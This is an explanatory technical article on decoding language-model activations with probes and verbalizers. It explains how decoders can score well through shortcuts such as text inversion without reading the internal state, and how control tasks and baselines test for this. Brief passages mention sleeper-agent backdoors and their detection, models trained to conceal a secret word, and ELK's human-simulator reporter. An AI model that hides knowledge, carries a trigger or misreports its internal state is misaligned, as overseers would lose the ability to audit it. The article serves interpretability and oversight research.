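# Surrogate shortcuts in probing: when a decoder predicts answers without using the internal state it is said to read

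## What a decoder is supposed to show, and how it can succeed without the state

Decoding means using a second system, the decoder, to predict something from the internal numbers that a neural network, the target model, produces while it runs. Researchers do this to find out what the target model has computed partway through, such as whether a language model has identified a word as a verb or a statement as false. Accurate predictions alone do not show that the target model holds the predicted information in some definite internal form and that the decoder has read it there, because a decoder can often reach the right answer another way.

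Most target models in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words, pieces of words, or single characters such as digits) and turns each token into a vector, typically some thousands of numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between token positions, and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. Both modules add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and this running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for a prompt $x$ as

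$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0(x)$ stands for the token vectors that enter the first layer and the sum collects everything the attention modules and MLPs have added since.

The token vectors remain in that sum. A later layer can add something that cancels them, but the architecture does not require this. Attention also copies information from one position to another, so the activation at the last token can contain information about earlier tokens. An activation deep in the network may therefore contain much of the prompt along with whatever the model has computed from it.

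### Probes and verbalizers

The simplest decoder is a probe, a small classifier. A researcher runs the target model on a set of labelled prompts, stores the activations from one layer, and trains the probe to predict each prompt's label from its activation. A linear probe scores each possible label with a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, then picks the label with the highest score. An MLP probe adds one or more nonlinear layers between the activation and the scores, so it can use combinations of entries that a weighted sum can't capture. The early studies reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) mostly looked for linguistic properties such as part of speech or tense. Each probe handles one question, and the researcher fixes the possible answers before training.

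A verbalizer has neither restriction. It is a language model that takes activations as input and answers in words, so a researcher can ask a new question without any further training.

A language model normally takes text as input, so a decoder needs another way to receive activations. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes one activation from the target model's run and starts a second run on an inspection prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". At a chosen layer, it overwrites the activation at the question mark with the stored one and lets the run continue. The examples in the prompt set a pattern of repetition, so the next token tends to name whatever the inserted vector represents. This takes no training if the same model does both runs. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains a decoder, which starts as a copy of the target model,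 on activations paired with questions and answers. It takes the activations of many tokens at layer 15 of the target model, patches them in at the decoder's layer 0, and supplies the question as ordinary text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds on LatentQA with a more varied training set and inserts the activations at placeholder tokens. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder per activation, and the question, in that order. After the oracle's second layer, the method rescales each activation $v_i$ to the length of the vector $h_i$ at its placeholder and adds it to that vector: $h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \, v_i / \lVert v_i\rVert$. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector because overwriting made the activations grow excessively during training.

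A newer design, the natural language autoencoder, pairs the verbalizer with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the verbalizer's description. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that training the two models together pushes the description to keep the information needed to rebuild the activation.

All of these methods put a capable language model between the activation and the answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledged that the layers after the insertion point can add information that the activation never stored. In their method, nothing from the original prompt except the activation enters the second run. The method shows that a piece of information can be recovered from the activation with the help of those later layers.

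### A constructed example, and some notation

A hypothetical target model that adds two digits provides an example small enough to check by hand. Its prompts have the form "7 + 5 =", where each digit runs from 0 to 9 and all 100 ordered pairs are equally likely. A researcher claims that somewhere in its middle layers the model holds a carry bit, an internal variable equal to 1 when the sum is at least ten and 0 otherwise.

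| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| X | the prompt | "7 + 5 =" |
| H | the activations that the target model computes from X | the vectors at one middle layer |
| Z | the candidate state: the internal variable that the researcher claims the target model holds | the carry bit |
| Q | the question for the decoder | "Is there a carry?" |
| Y | the correct answer to Q | "yes" |

Z is only a candidate, because the target model may not contain it. The model might have memorised all hundred sums, and might produce 12 for 7 + 5 without any internal carry bit.

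For a given target model, the same prompt X always yields the same activations H, and Z, if it exists, is a function of H. The prompt and the model's weights together therefore determine Z. In most interesting cases the weights are needed because they hold what the model learned in training, but whether a sum produces a carry depends on the prompt alone. A first digit of 0 never produces a carry, 1 produces one only with 9, 2 produces one with two partners, and so on up to nine partners for 9, which gives 45 pairs out of 100. A decoder that ignored H and always answered "no carry" would therefore score 55%. A decoder that recovered both digits from H and added them would score 100%, both on the model that memorised its sums and on one with a real carry bit.

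The researcher calculates the labels, Y, from the digits, because if Z could be inspected directly, there would be no need for a decoder. Training therefore gives the decoder the same reward for matching the arithmetic whether or not it uses a carry bit.

### Decodable, read, used

Suppose a decoder scores 100% on pairs of digits that were absent from its training data. A researcher might conclude that Z is decodable from H, that this decoder reads Z, or that the target model uses Z. People often treat support for one of these claims as support for another, but each claim needs separate evidence.

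"Z is decodable from H" is a claim about information, and it holds if some procedure can recover the value Z should have from the activations. A high score on fresh examples supports this claim directly, but the claim is weak. If H carries the two digits, then everything that follows from them is decodable from H, including whether their product is even, which an adding model has no reason to work out. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that is *computable from* a representation and one that is *encoded in* it. A high score from a complex probe does not show whether the property is encoded or only computable.

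"This decoder reads Z" means that the decoder's output depends on the part of H that holds the carry bit, and would change if the bit changed while the digits stayed the same. A decoder that follows only the digits can get the same score as one that follows the bit.

The claim that the target model uses Z means that its later layers take the carry bit as an input when they produce the sum. The decoder's accuracy cannot establish this, because researchers train the decoder separately, on activations from an already trained model. Belinkov treats this gap as a main limitation of probing. He describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained target models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help those models with their task, but a probe could still learn to predict it. Activations can also contain what Barez and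 colleagues describe as leftovers from earlier processing, which no later layer uses.

A decoder may accurately read a carry bit that the target model computes but does not use, because the model produces its sums from memory. Conversely, the model may depend on the carry bit for every answer while the decoder predicts those answers from the digits alone. Showing that a model uses a state therefore does not show that a particular decoder reads it, so the two claims need separate tests.

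For some purposes, decodability is enough. Barez and colleagues cite a linear detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then switch to a harmful policy. The detector separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99% (AUROC measures how well a score ranks one class above another; 50% is chance). Such a filter only has to flag the right prompts, which it can do without any account of the mechanism. Reporting what the target model has concluded or is concealing requires the stronger claim that the decoder reads the model's internal state.

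### Three routes to a right answer

A decoder can produce the same correct output, "yes" for 7 + 5, in three ways. It can read Z by locating the carry bit in H and reporting it. It can recover X from H and compute Y by picking out the 7 and the 5 and adding them. Or it can supply Y without using H, drawing on its training or on how often each answer occurs in the data.

Recovering all or part of the prompt from the activations is called text inversion. When Pan and colleagues designed LatentQA, they masked the prompt's tokens because their decoder could otherwise "cheat" by reading them out of the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model solely to reconstruct prompts from activations. It reconstructed them with high fidelity when it received the activations of every token, and less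 well when it received those of a single token.

A decoder can succeed without reading Z even if it does not recover the prompt word for word. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the activation-oracle work, a target model represents several facts about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess demographics might read those facts from the activations and make the inference itself. Its answer, "Irish", could be correct about the user but wrong as a description of the target model. Here the oracle does use internal information, but only the facts from which Z could be inferred.

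Li and colleagues use a figure about a person named Alice to illustrate how a decoder's own knowledge can contribute to its answers. The target model processes a text that mentions her, and the verbalizer receives the resulting activations, H, and has to name her country of origin. In one panel, the activations supply the country. In the other, the verbalizer recovers only the input text, including Alice's name, from H and fills in the country from its own knowledge of her. This combination of text inversion and the decoder's own knowledge is probably how the shortcut most often works in a verbalizer. Only the first panel shows a case that could convey what Li and colleagues call privileged information, which a researcher can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

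The usual choice of verbalizer makes the two panels especially hard to tell apart. LatentQA decoders and activation oracles normally start as copies of the target model, so they already have whatever it learned about Alice in its original training. We would therefore expect the verbalizer and the target to agree about her country whether or not the verbalizer uses the target's internal state.

A decoder can get answers right from label frequencies alone, as the 55% for "no carry" shows. Generous scoring makes the problem worse. In the usual evaluation of Patchscopes, the researcher patches one activation into each layer of the verbalizer in turn, collects an output each time, and counts the answer as correct if any output contains the right label. Li and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the method's successes in naming the favourite sports and board games of invented people.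 There are few sports or board games to choose from, and the verbalizer gets dozens of attempts.

Part of the difficulty comes from how verbalizers are designed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) points out that in most trained verbalizers, a single model receives the activation and the question together and answers directly, which mixes reading the activation with answering the question. In the paper's own method, one model turns the activation into text without seeing the question, and another answers from that text alone. This allows the intermediate text to be inspected, but it does not rule out the shortcut, because the first model's task is to reconstruct the input.

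A decoder takes a surrogate shortcut when it gets the right answer from features of the prompt or its own knowledge instead of from the candidate state. The name is descriptive, not an established term, and researchers have several names for parts of the problem. In the older literature on probes, the worry was that a large probe might "learn the task" itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) puts it. For verbalizers, the common term is text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats it as the usual objection to reading activations in natural language, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives it as the chief reason oracles are hard to evaluate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has a separate description for explanations that draw on the verbalizer's processing instead of the target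 model's.

### Where the prompt does not give the answer away

The shortcut does little practical harm in the digits example, because anyone who wants to know the carry can add the numbers. A decoder is worth using when the answer can't be worked out from the prompt, most clearly in an audit of a model that may be concealing something.

Karvonen and colleagues test their oracles on models of this sort. In the Taboo task, which they took from Cywiński and colleagues, each target model is trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The word is in the model's weights but not in the prompt, so even a perfect reconstruction of the prompt would not contain it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a direct comparison of similar models. Three fine-tuned copies of one base model, each with its own secret word, received identical text, and the verbalizer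 gave three different answers. Text inversion cannot produce that difference, because all three copies received the same text.

Other audits are less conclusive. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes tests for knowledge that a model can't or won't state when asked, and one of them uses English essays by writers who have one of nine native languages. The target model may well represent a writer's native language, since that would help it predict the next word. But the essay itself contains the evidence, so a verbalizer that recovered enough of the phrasing could infer the language even if the target model had not, just as the oracle in Anthropic's example could infer "Irish". A score obtained this way would not show how well the verbalizer performs on a model whose hidden knowledge is only in its weights.

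## Why a flexible decoder can ignore the state, and how to choose its capacity

Whether a decoder can take a surrogate shortcut on a given question depends on how much of the prompt it can recover from the activations and how much computation it can do with that information. Researchers have little control over how much of the prompt the activations preserve, but they do choose the decoder's capacity.

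### What the activations can hold

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 produce a carry, so before anyone sees the prompt "7 + 5 =", the uncertainty about whether there is a carry is 0.993 bits, slightly less than for a fair coin toss. The prompt determines the carry, so seeing it removes all of this uncertainty. The reduction of 0.993 bits is the mutual information between prompt and answer, $I(X;Y)$.

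With its weights fixed, the target model computes H from X and from nothing else. The data processing inequality then sets a ceiling on what H can reveal:

$$I(H;Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Anyone with the prompt X can run the model on it to obtain the internal state H, so any prediction that can be made from H can also be made from X.

For a single known model with fixed weights, H adds no information once X is known. But if a researcher picks one of the Taboo models at random, the activations can carry information about its secret word that the prompt lacks.

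The inequality allows H to hold much less information than X, since a network could discard most of its input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models do not. It proves that in a transformer that reads from left to right, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The map from prompts to activations is then injective, meaning that the activation determines the prompt. If so, H holds as much information about Y as X does, and $I(H;Y) = I(X;Y)$.

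In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between any two prompts' last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. Because the transformer's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of producing a collision, where both prompts give the same activation. Training does not create collisions either, because gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume into a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions.

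The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions, and its conclusion can fail if a designer gives two tokens the same vector or if activations are rounded. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits, but a modest number after rounding to 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest pairs of prompts also moved closer together as the prompts grew longer.

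Even when two prompts produce different activations, recovering the prompts from those activations may be impractical. Nikolaou and colleagues provide an algorithm for doing this, called SIPIT. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT recovers the prompt from left to right. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the next one, runs the model, and keeps the token whose activation matches the observed one. This requires the activations at every position. Recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for it to future work. This is consistent with the trained inverter described earlier, which did worse with a single token's activations than with all of them.

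A strong enough decoder can therefore compute from H anything that follows from the prompt, whether or not the target model computed it.

### The case for the strongest probe

One response is to accept this and use the best decoder available. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) recommended this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, against the common view that probes should be simple. They defined probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a linguistic property such as part of speech. A probe that outputs probabilities has an average log loss, which penalizes it for assigning a low probability to the correct label. This loss cannot fall below the uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known. Subtracting the loss from the initial uncertainty therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. More accurate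 probabilities tighten the bound, while a weak probe only underestimates the information. Under this definition, there is no need to decide whether a probe has found linguistic structure or "learned the task", because both descriptions refer to the same quantity.

The same mathematics makes the estimate uninformative about the target model, as Pimentel and colleagues pointed out. They studied BERT, a transformer that gives each word a vector depending on the whole sentence, and assumed that all these vectors are distinct. (The later injectivity theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions.) Under this assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far the sentence determines the part of speech, which is a fact about the language. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*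 (2021) also argues that a sufficiently complex probe with infinite data would estimate a value that reveals little about the representations.

Experiments in the 2020 paper show that real probes fall short of this limit. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT in eleven languages with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText's to 0.39. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and fastText left 0.23. Perfect probes could not have produced the Turkish result, because a BERT vector that identifies the whole sentence also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this result to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. Their estimates therefore depended on how easily a probe could extract the information, and the paper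 ends with a call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

### Usable information

A footnote in their paper names one possible candidate for such a definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a limited observer can learn. They first fix a predictive family $\mathcal V$, the set of predictors that the observer may use, for example all linear probes. Each predictor $f$ takes an activation, or no input at all ($\varnothing$), and returns a probability for every possible answer. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family achieves. With Ent for uncertainty, since H already stands for the activations, this is

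$$\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid H)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[H](Y)\big],$$

and the usable information, or V-information, is the reduction that the activations bring about:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to Y)=\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid H).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, the data processing inequality no longer holds, which makes the measure useful for comparing layers. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message and its plain text. Both have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt the message can use only the plain text. Decryption therefore adds usable information without adding mutual information. A network layer can do the same when it turns a property that was hard to extract into one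 that a weighted sum can pick out. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the converse case, in which a representation has high total information about a property but low usable information because it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear way.

V-information depends on the chosen family of decoders, $\mathcal V$, so researchers still have to decide how much capacity to allow. For linear probes, it measures what a single weighted sum could extract from a layer, which is roughly what one later unit of the target model could do with that layer. For verbalizers, $\mathcal V$ contains language models that have their own knowledge and can draw their own inferences. An essay's activations will then have high V-information about the writer's native language, whether or not the target model has inferred it. Causal tests require the same choice,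 because an unrestricted map between a model's activations and a proposed algorithm can make almost any algorithm appear to fit.

### Two digits and a linear probe

Many researchers choose linear probes to limit the decoder's capacity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) gives the usual justification, that such probes are simple enough to read what a state encodes without learning the task themselves. We can check this with the adding model.

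Suppose the model's middle layer contains a copy of the two digits and no carry bit. Each digit is one-hot encoded as ten entries, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position gives the digit's value. A linear probe can weight each entry by the value it stands for, so that its score is the sum of the two digits, such as 12 for 7 + 5. With a threshold of 9.5, the probe predicts the carry correctly for all 100 pairs, even though the model has computed nothing in that layer.

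The same kind of probe cannot reliably predict whether the sum is odd or even. Any linear score on this layer has the form $f(a)+g(b)$, a number for the first digit plus a number for the second. The pairs 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 have odd sums, and the pairs 2 + 4 and 3 + 5 have even sums. The scores of the two odd cases add up to $f(2)+g(5)+f(3)+g(4)$, and so do the scores of the two even cases. No threshold can have both odd cases above it and both even cases below, so the probe gets at least one of the four wrong. The same argument works for any choice of one even and one odd value for each digit, and these groups of four cover all the pairs equally often, so no linear probe can exceed 75% accuracy. A probe that answers "odd" unless both digits are even reaches 75%.

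Ordinary training does not achieve even this. A linear probe minimizes log loss on this task by giving every pair a probability of one half. Its usable information about the parity of the sum is therefore zero, although the mutual information is one bit.

A network with two hidden units can compute whether the sum of two digits is odd. One unit counts the odd digits, giving 0, 1 or 2. The other subtracts 1 from that count and replaces a negative result with 0, giving 0, 0 or 1. Subtracting twice the second output from the first gives 1 when exactly one digit is odd, which is when the sum is odd, and 0 otherwise. With another unit for the sum, the network can also handle the carry.

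A linear probe can therefore still take the shortcut, and its failures don't show what the target model computes. On this layer, the probe can also determine whether the product of the digits is even, which the model never needs for addition. It fails on the parity of the sum, even though that parity follows from the last digit of the answer the model has to print. The difference comes from how each task relates to the one-hot format.

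### Why training may settle on the shortcut

A decoder that can take the shortcut won't necessarily take it. If the layer contains both the digits and a carry bit, training could in principle produce a decoder that computes the answer from the digits or one that reads the carry bit. Experience with a different kind of model suggests that a capable decoder may leave an informative input unused.

A variational autoencoder compresses each example, such as a sentence $s$, into a short code $c$, and trains a decoder to rebuild the sentence from the code. Training maximises

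$$\mathbb E_{q(c\mid s)}\big[\log p(s\mid c)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c\mid s)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as the distribution of codes for this sentence, $q(c\mid s)$, departs from a fixed default, $p(c)$. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2016) used a decoder that predicts each word from both the code and the preceding words. The preceding words are often enough to predict the next one fairly well. In most of their training runs, the penalty fell to nearly zero, so every sentence had the default distribution of codes, and the decoder ignored the code. Researchers call this posterior collapse. Bowman and colleagues countered it by phasing in the penalty and by hiding some of the preceding words, which weakened the decoder enough that it had to use the code.

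The parallel with probing is loose, because a probe or verbalizer is normally not penalized for using its input, and it has a reason to use H, which contains the digits. In both cases, though, a second source of information lowers the training loss only to the extent that it adds to the first. Once a decoder adds the digits correctly, its loss is close to zero, and learning to locate the carry bit would lower it very little.

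Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a harder version of the problem in the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a powerful model predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond after it has gone. The predictor may represent the theft internally. The aim is to train a second system, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the training labels for cases where they can judge the answer.

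Two kinds of reporter would fit those labels. A direct translator reads the candidate state and reports what the predictor has concluded about the diamond. A human simulator takes a surrogate shortcut, reporting what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match wherever people judge correctly, so the training data cannot distinguish them, but they differ when someone makes the video misleading.

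The report considers two penalties that might make training favour the translator. A penalty on complexity could help if a reporter that looks up an existing conclusion is simpler than one that models a person. The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world so differently from us that translating its state is more complex than modelling a person. A larger predictor can make the translation more complex, while the complexity of modelling a person stays the same. A penalty on computation time could help because the predictor has already done the inference, so the translator need not repeat it. But finding a human concept in a vast and unfamiliar model may take more computation than simulating a person.

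The digits example can illustrate both the hope and the counterexample. Suppose the layer holds the two one-hot digits and, in a twenty-first entry, a carry bit. Weight decay, a common penalty, adds the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. Suppose also that the score must be at least +1 for every pair with a carry and at most −1 for every other pair, and that the constant term is not penalised. A decoder that reads the bit needs only one weight of 2, which gives a penalty of 4. A decoder that uses only the digits needs weights that rise by at least 2 from each value of a digit to the next, and the smallest possible penalty for such weights is 660. Weight decay therefore strongly favours reading the bit.

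The advantage depends on how the model stores the bit. If the bit is a thirteenth of the size of the digit entries, reading it takes a capacity of 676, more than using the digits does. The model could also encode the carry in two entries. One marks whether the first digit is odd, and the other holds the same value, flipped when there is a carry, so the carry is 1 exactly when the entries differ. A linear probe cannot read the carry from these entries, for the same reason it cannot compute the parity of the sum, but it can still work out the carry from the digits. Limiting the decoder to linear probes would therefore stop it from reading the state in this model while still allowing the shortcut.

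### Control tasks and selectivity

No fixed limit on capacity is safe, so researchers need to measure what a particular probe can do by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving the probe a second task whose labels no target model could have learned. In their control task for part-of-speech tagging, each distinct word is randomly assigned one of the 45 tags and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog", for example, might be labelled a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising the tag. The best achievable score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

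Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity means that the probe does well on the real task although it is poor at memorising arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on newspaper text processed by ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from recurrent networks. For its first contextual layer they obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

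| Probe for part of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one layer of 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one layer of 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the default linear probe with the default MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so the extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Using fewer training examples and a suitable amount of weight decay also helped, but dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not.

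A second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, shows a drawback of choosing a probe by selectivity alone. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by a weighted product of their vectors, reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP reached 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7, so it learned the random rule slightly better than the grammar. Hewitt and Liang inferred that a bilinear probe cannot access some of the syntactic information in ELMo, and accepted that a researcher might prefer the MLP in such cases.

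They also used selectivity to question a comparison between layers. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identities, which are easier to decode from that layer and help a probe guess the tag.

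Later work has adopted the check as routine. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, report that a small nonlinear probe scored 96% on parts of speech and 63% on the control task. They trained the probe on the control task for the same number of updates as on the real task, so the 33-point gap reflects what the probe could memorise in that many updates.

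### What selectivity leaves out

Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising words, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They also noted that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for words it has not seen. Their objection is strong if the aim is to measure information. It is weaker if the aim is to find out whether the target model or the probe worked out the answer, since a memorising probe can score well on a representation that does little more than identify the word.

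*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a more damaging result. If only the probe can learn the control task, control accuracy should not depend on which representation the probe receives. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this by training probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. With the reset weights, an MLP probe's control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and a linear probe's from 48.8% to 35.8%. Their own method, which puts trainable vectors in front of the text and has GPT-2 itself produce the label, fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. Control accuracy therefore depends both on how well the probe memorises and on how easily it can identify each word from the representation.

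That method ranked worst of the three probes on one common safeguard, selectivity, and best on the other, how little a probe can learn from the random network. Its selectivity was 19.8 points, against 40.8 for the linear probe. With the random network, it scored 13.1% on the real task, barely above the 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP reached 47.9%. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations, because a difference between layers or models may come from the representation as much as from the probe.

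The digits example is an extreme case of the same ambiguity. Suppose we randomly assign "yes" or "no" to each value of the first digit and train a linear probe on the one-hot layer to predict that label. The probe will score 100%, just as it does on the carry, so its selectivity is zero. This correctly indicates that the prompt is easy to recover from the layer, but selectivity would still be zero if the layer also contained a carry bit and the probe read it.

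For verbalizers, a control task with random labels can also mislead by showing high selectivity when a shortcut accounts for every correct answer. The control measures whether the decoder can identify an input and attach an arbitrary label to it. A verbalizer that recovers Alice's name can supply her actual country without any memorising, but it would do badly if the researcher assigned countries to people at random and gave it little training.

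### Description length and complexity curves

Selectivity compares two final accuracies but doesn't measure how much effort the probe needed to reach them. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring that effort in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If a simple rule connects the activations to the labels, the message can be short. If the rule is complicated, describing it uses up the bits it saves on the labels.

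In one of their two versions, the online code, the message goes out in blocks. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any model, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those examples, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the last of the $S$ blocks:

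$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1},\dots,h_{t_{i+1}}\big).$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on them. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples gives a shorter code than one that needs most of the data, even if both finish with the same accuracy. In the other version, the variational code, the sender also transmits the probe's weights, so a more complex probe directly lengthens the code. Voita and Titov tried both versions on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. The random labels needed much longer codes than the real ones, even where a probe predicted both accurately, and code length varied less than accuracy across probe settings.

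*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* also uses a measure that depends on the amount of training data. This measure, Bayesian mutual information, is zero when there is no training data and approaches the true mutual information as the amount of data grows.

A short code shows that the answer is easy to extract, but not that the target model computed it. For example, the carry is easy to extract from one-hot digits that the model has merely copied. Verbalizers add another problem because the sender and receiver would presumably both start with the pretrained language model. Its knowledge of countries, people and arithmetic would then add nothing to the code length, so an answer it infers from the recovered prompt would take few bits.

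Results from a single capacity setting can mislead, so reporting a range is more informative. Pimentel and colleagues proposed treating accuracy and complexity as a trade-off and plotting the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. To build such a curve, a researcher trains probes of increasing size on the same activations and training examples, for instance linear probes of low and then full rank, followed by MLPs with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units. Control accuracy and code length are best plotted against the same capacity axis. If real accuracy levels off early while control accuracy keeps rising, as in Hewitt and Liang's tagging results, the smaller probe is the better choice. If real accuracy keeps rising with capacity, the property may be encoded nonlinearly, or the larger probes may be computing it themselves, and the curve cannot distinguish these explanations.

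Shrinking a verbalizer in this way would leave it unable to answer questions in words. The practical alternative is to narrow the channel that carries activations to it.

### Controls aimed at a named shortcut

Random labels test a decoder's general ability to memorise, but a researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can design the control around it. Mehrafarin and Konstas do this for language models that write out their reasoning before answering (chain of thought). They inserted the activation at each token of the chain into a separate run in which the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled the activation "recovering" if that run produced the correct answer and "failed" otherwise, then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activation alone. Across 25 reasoning tasks, the probe achieved an average AUROC of 0.84 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5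 7B.

Activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by estimating an activation's position in the chain and predicting the usual success rate for that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two sets of control probes to measure this. The *origin* control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. The *within-position* control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer correspond to particular questions, so a probe can do no better than predict that rate.

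On LLaMA, the origin control reached an average AUROC of 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552, where 0.5 is chance. The activations contain some information about position, but position accounts for only a small part of the real probe's performance. All 50 probes scored higher than their within-position controls, by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA and 0.263 on Qwen. But the margin was small on questions about causal judgement, where the Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.524, only 0.042 above its control.

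This is much more specific evidence than a high score from a linear probe, but it addresses only one shortcut. Some questions may be easier than others at every position, and a probe could recognise an easy question from its wording. The token at a given position may also help predict whether the insertion will work, for example if it belongs to a step that states a result. Shuffling labels within a position breaks both connections in the control but leaves them in the real task, so they may account for part of the remaining gap. To exclude them, the researcher would have to shuffle labels only among activations with the same position, token and question difficulty.

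## Measuring what can be predicted without the state

A shuffled-label control addresses only the shortcut the researcher designed it to address. A broader check is to build a second predictor that cannot use the candidate state, ask it the same questions, and compare its accuracy with the decoder's. If the two score about the same, the decoder's accuracy is no evidence that it reads the state.

### Partial-input baselines in language inference

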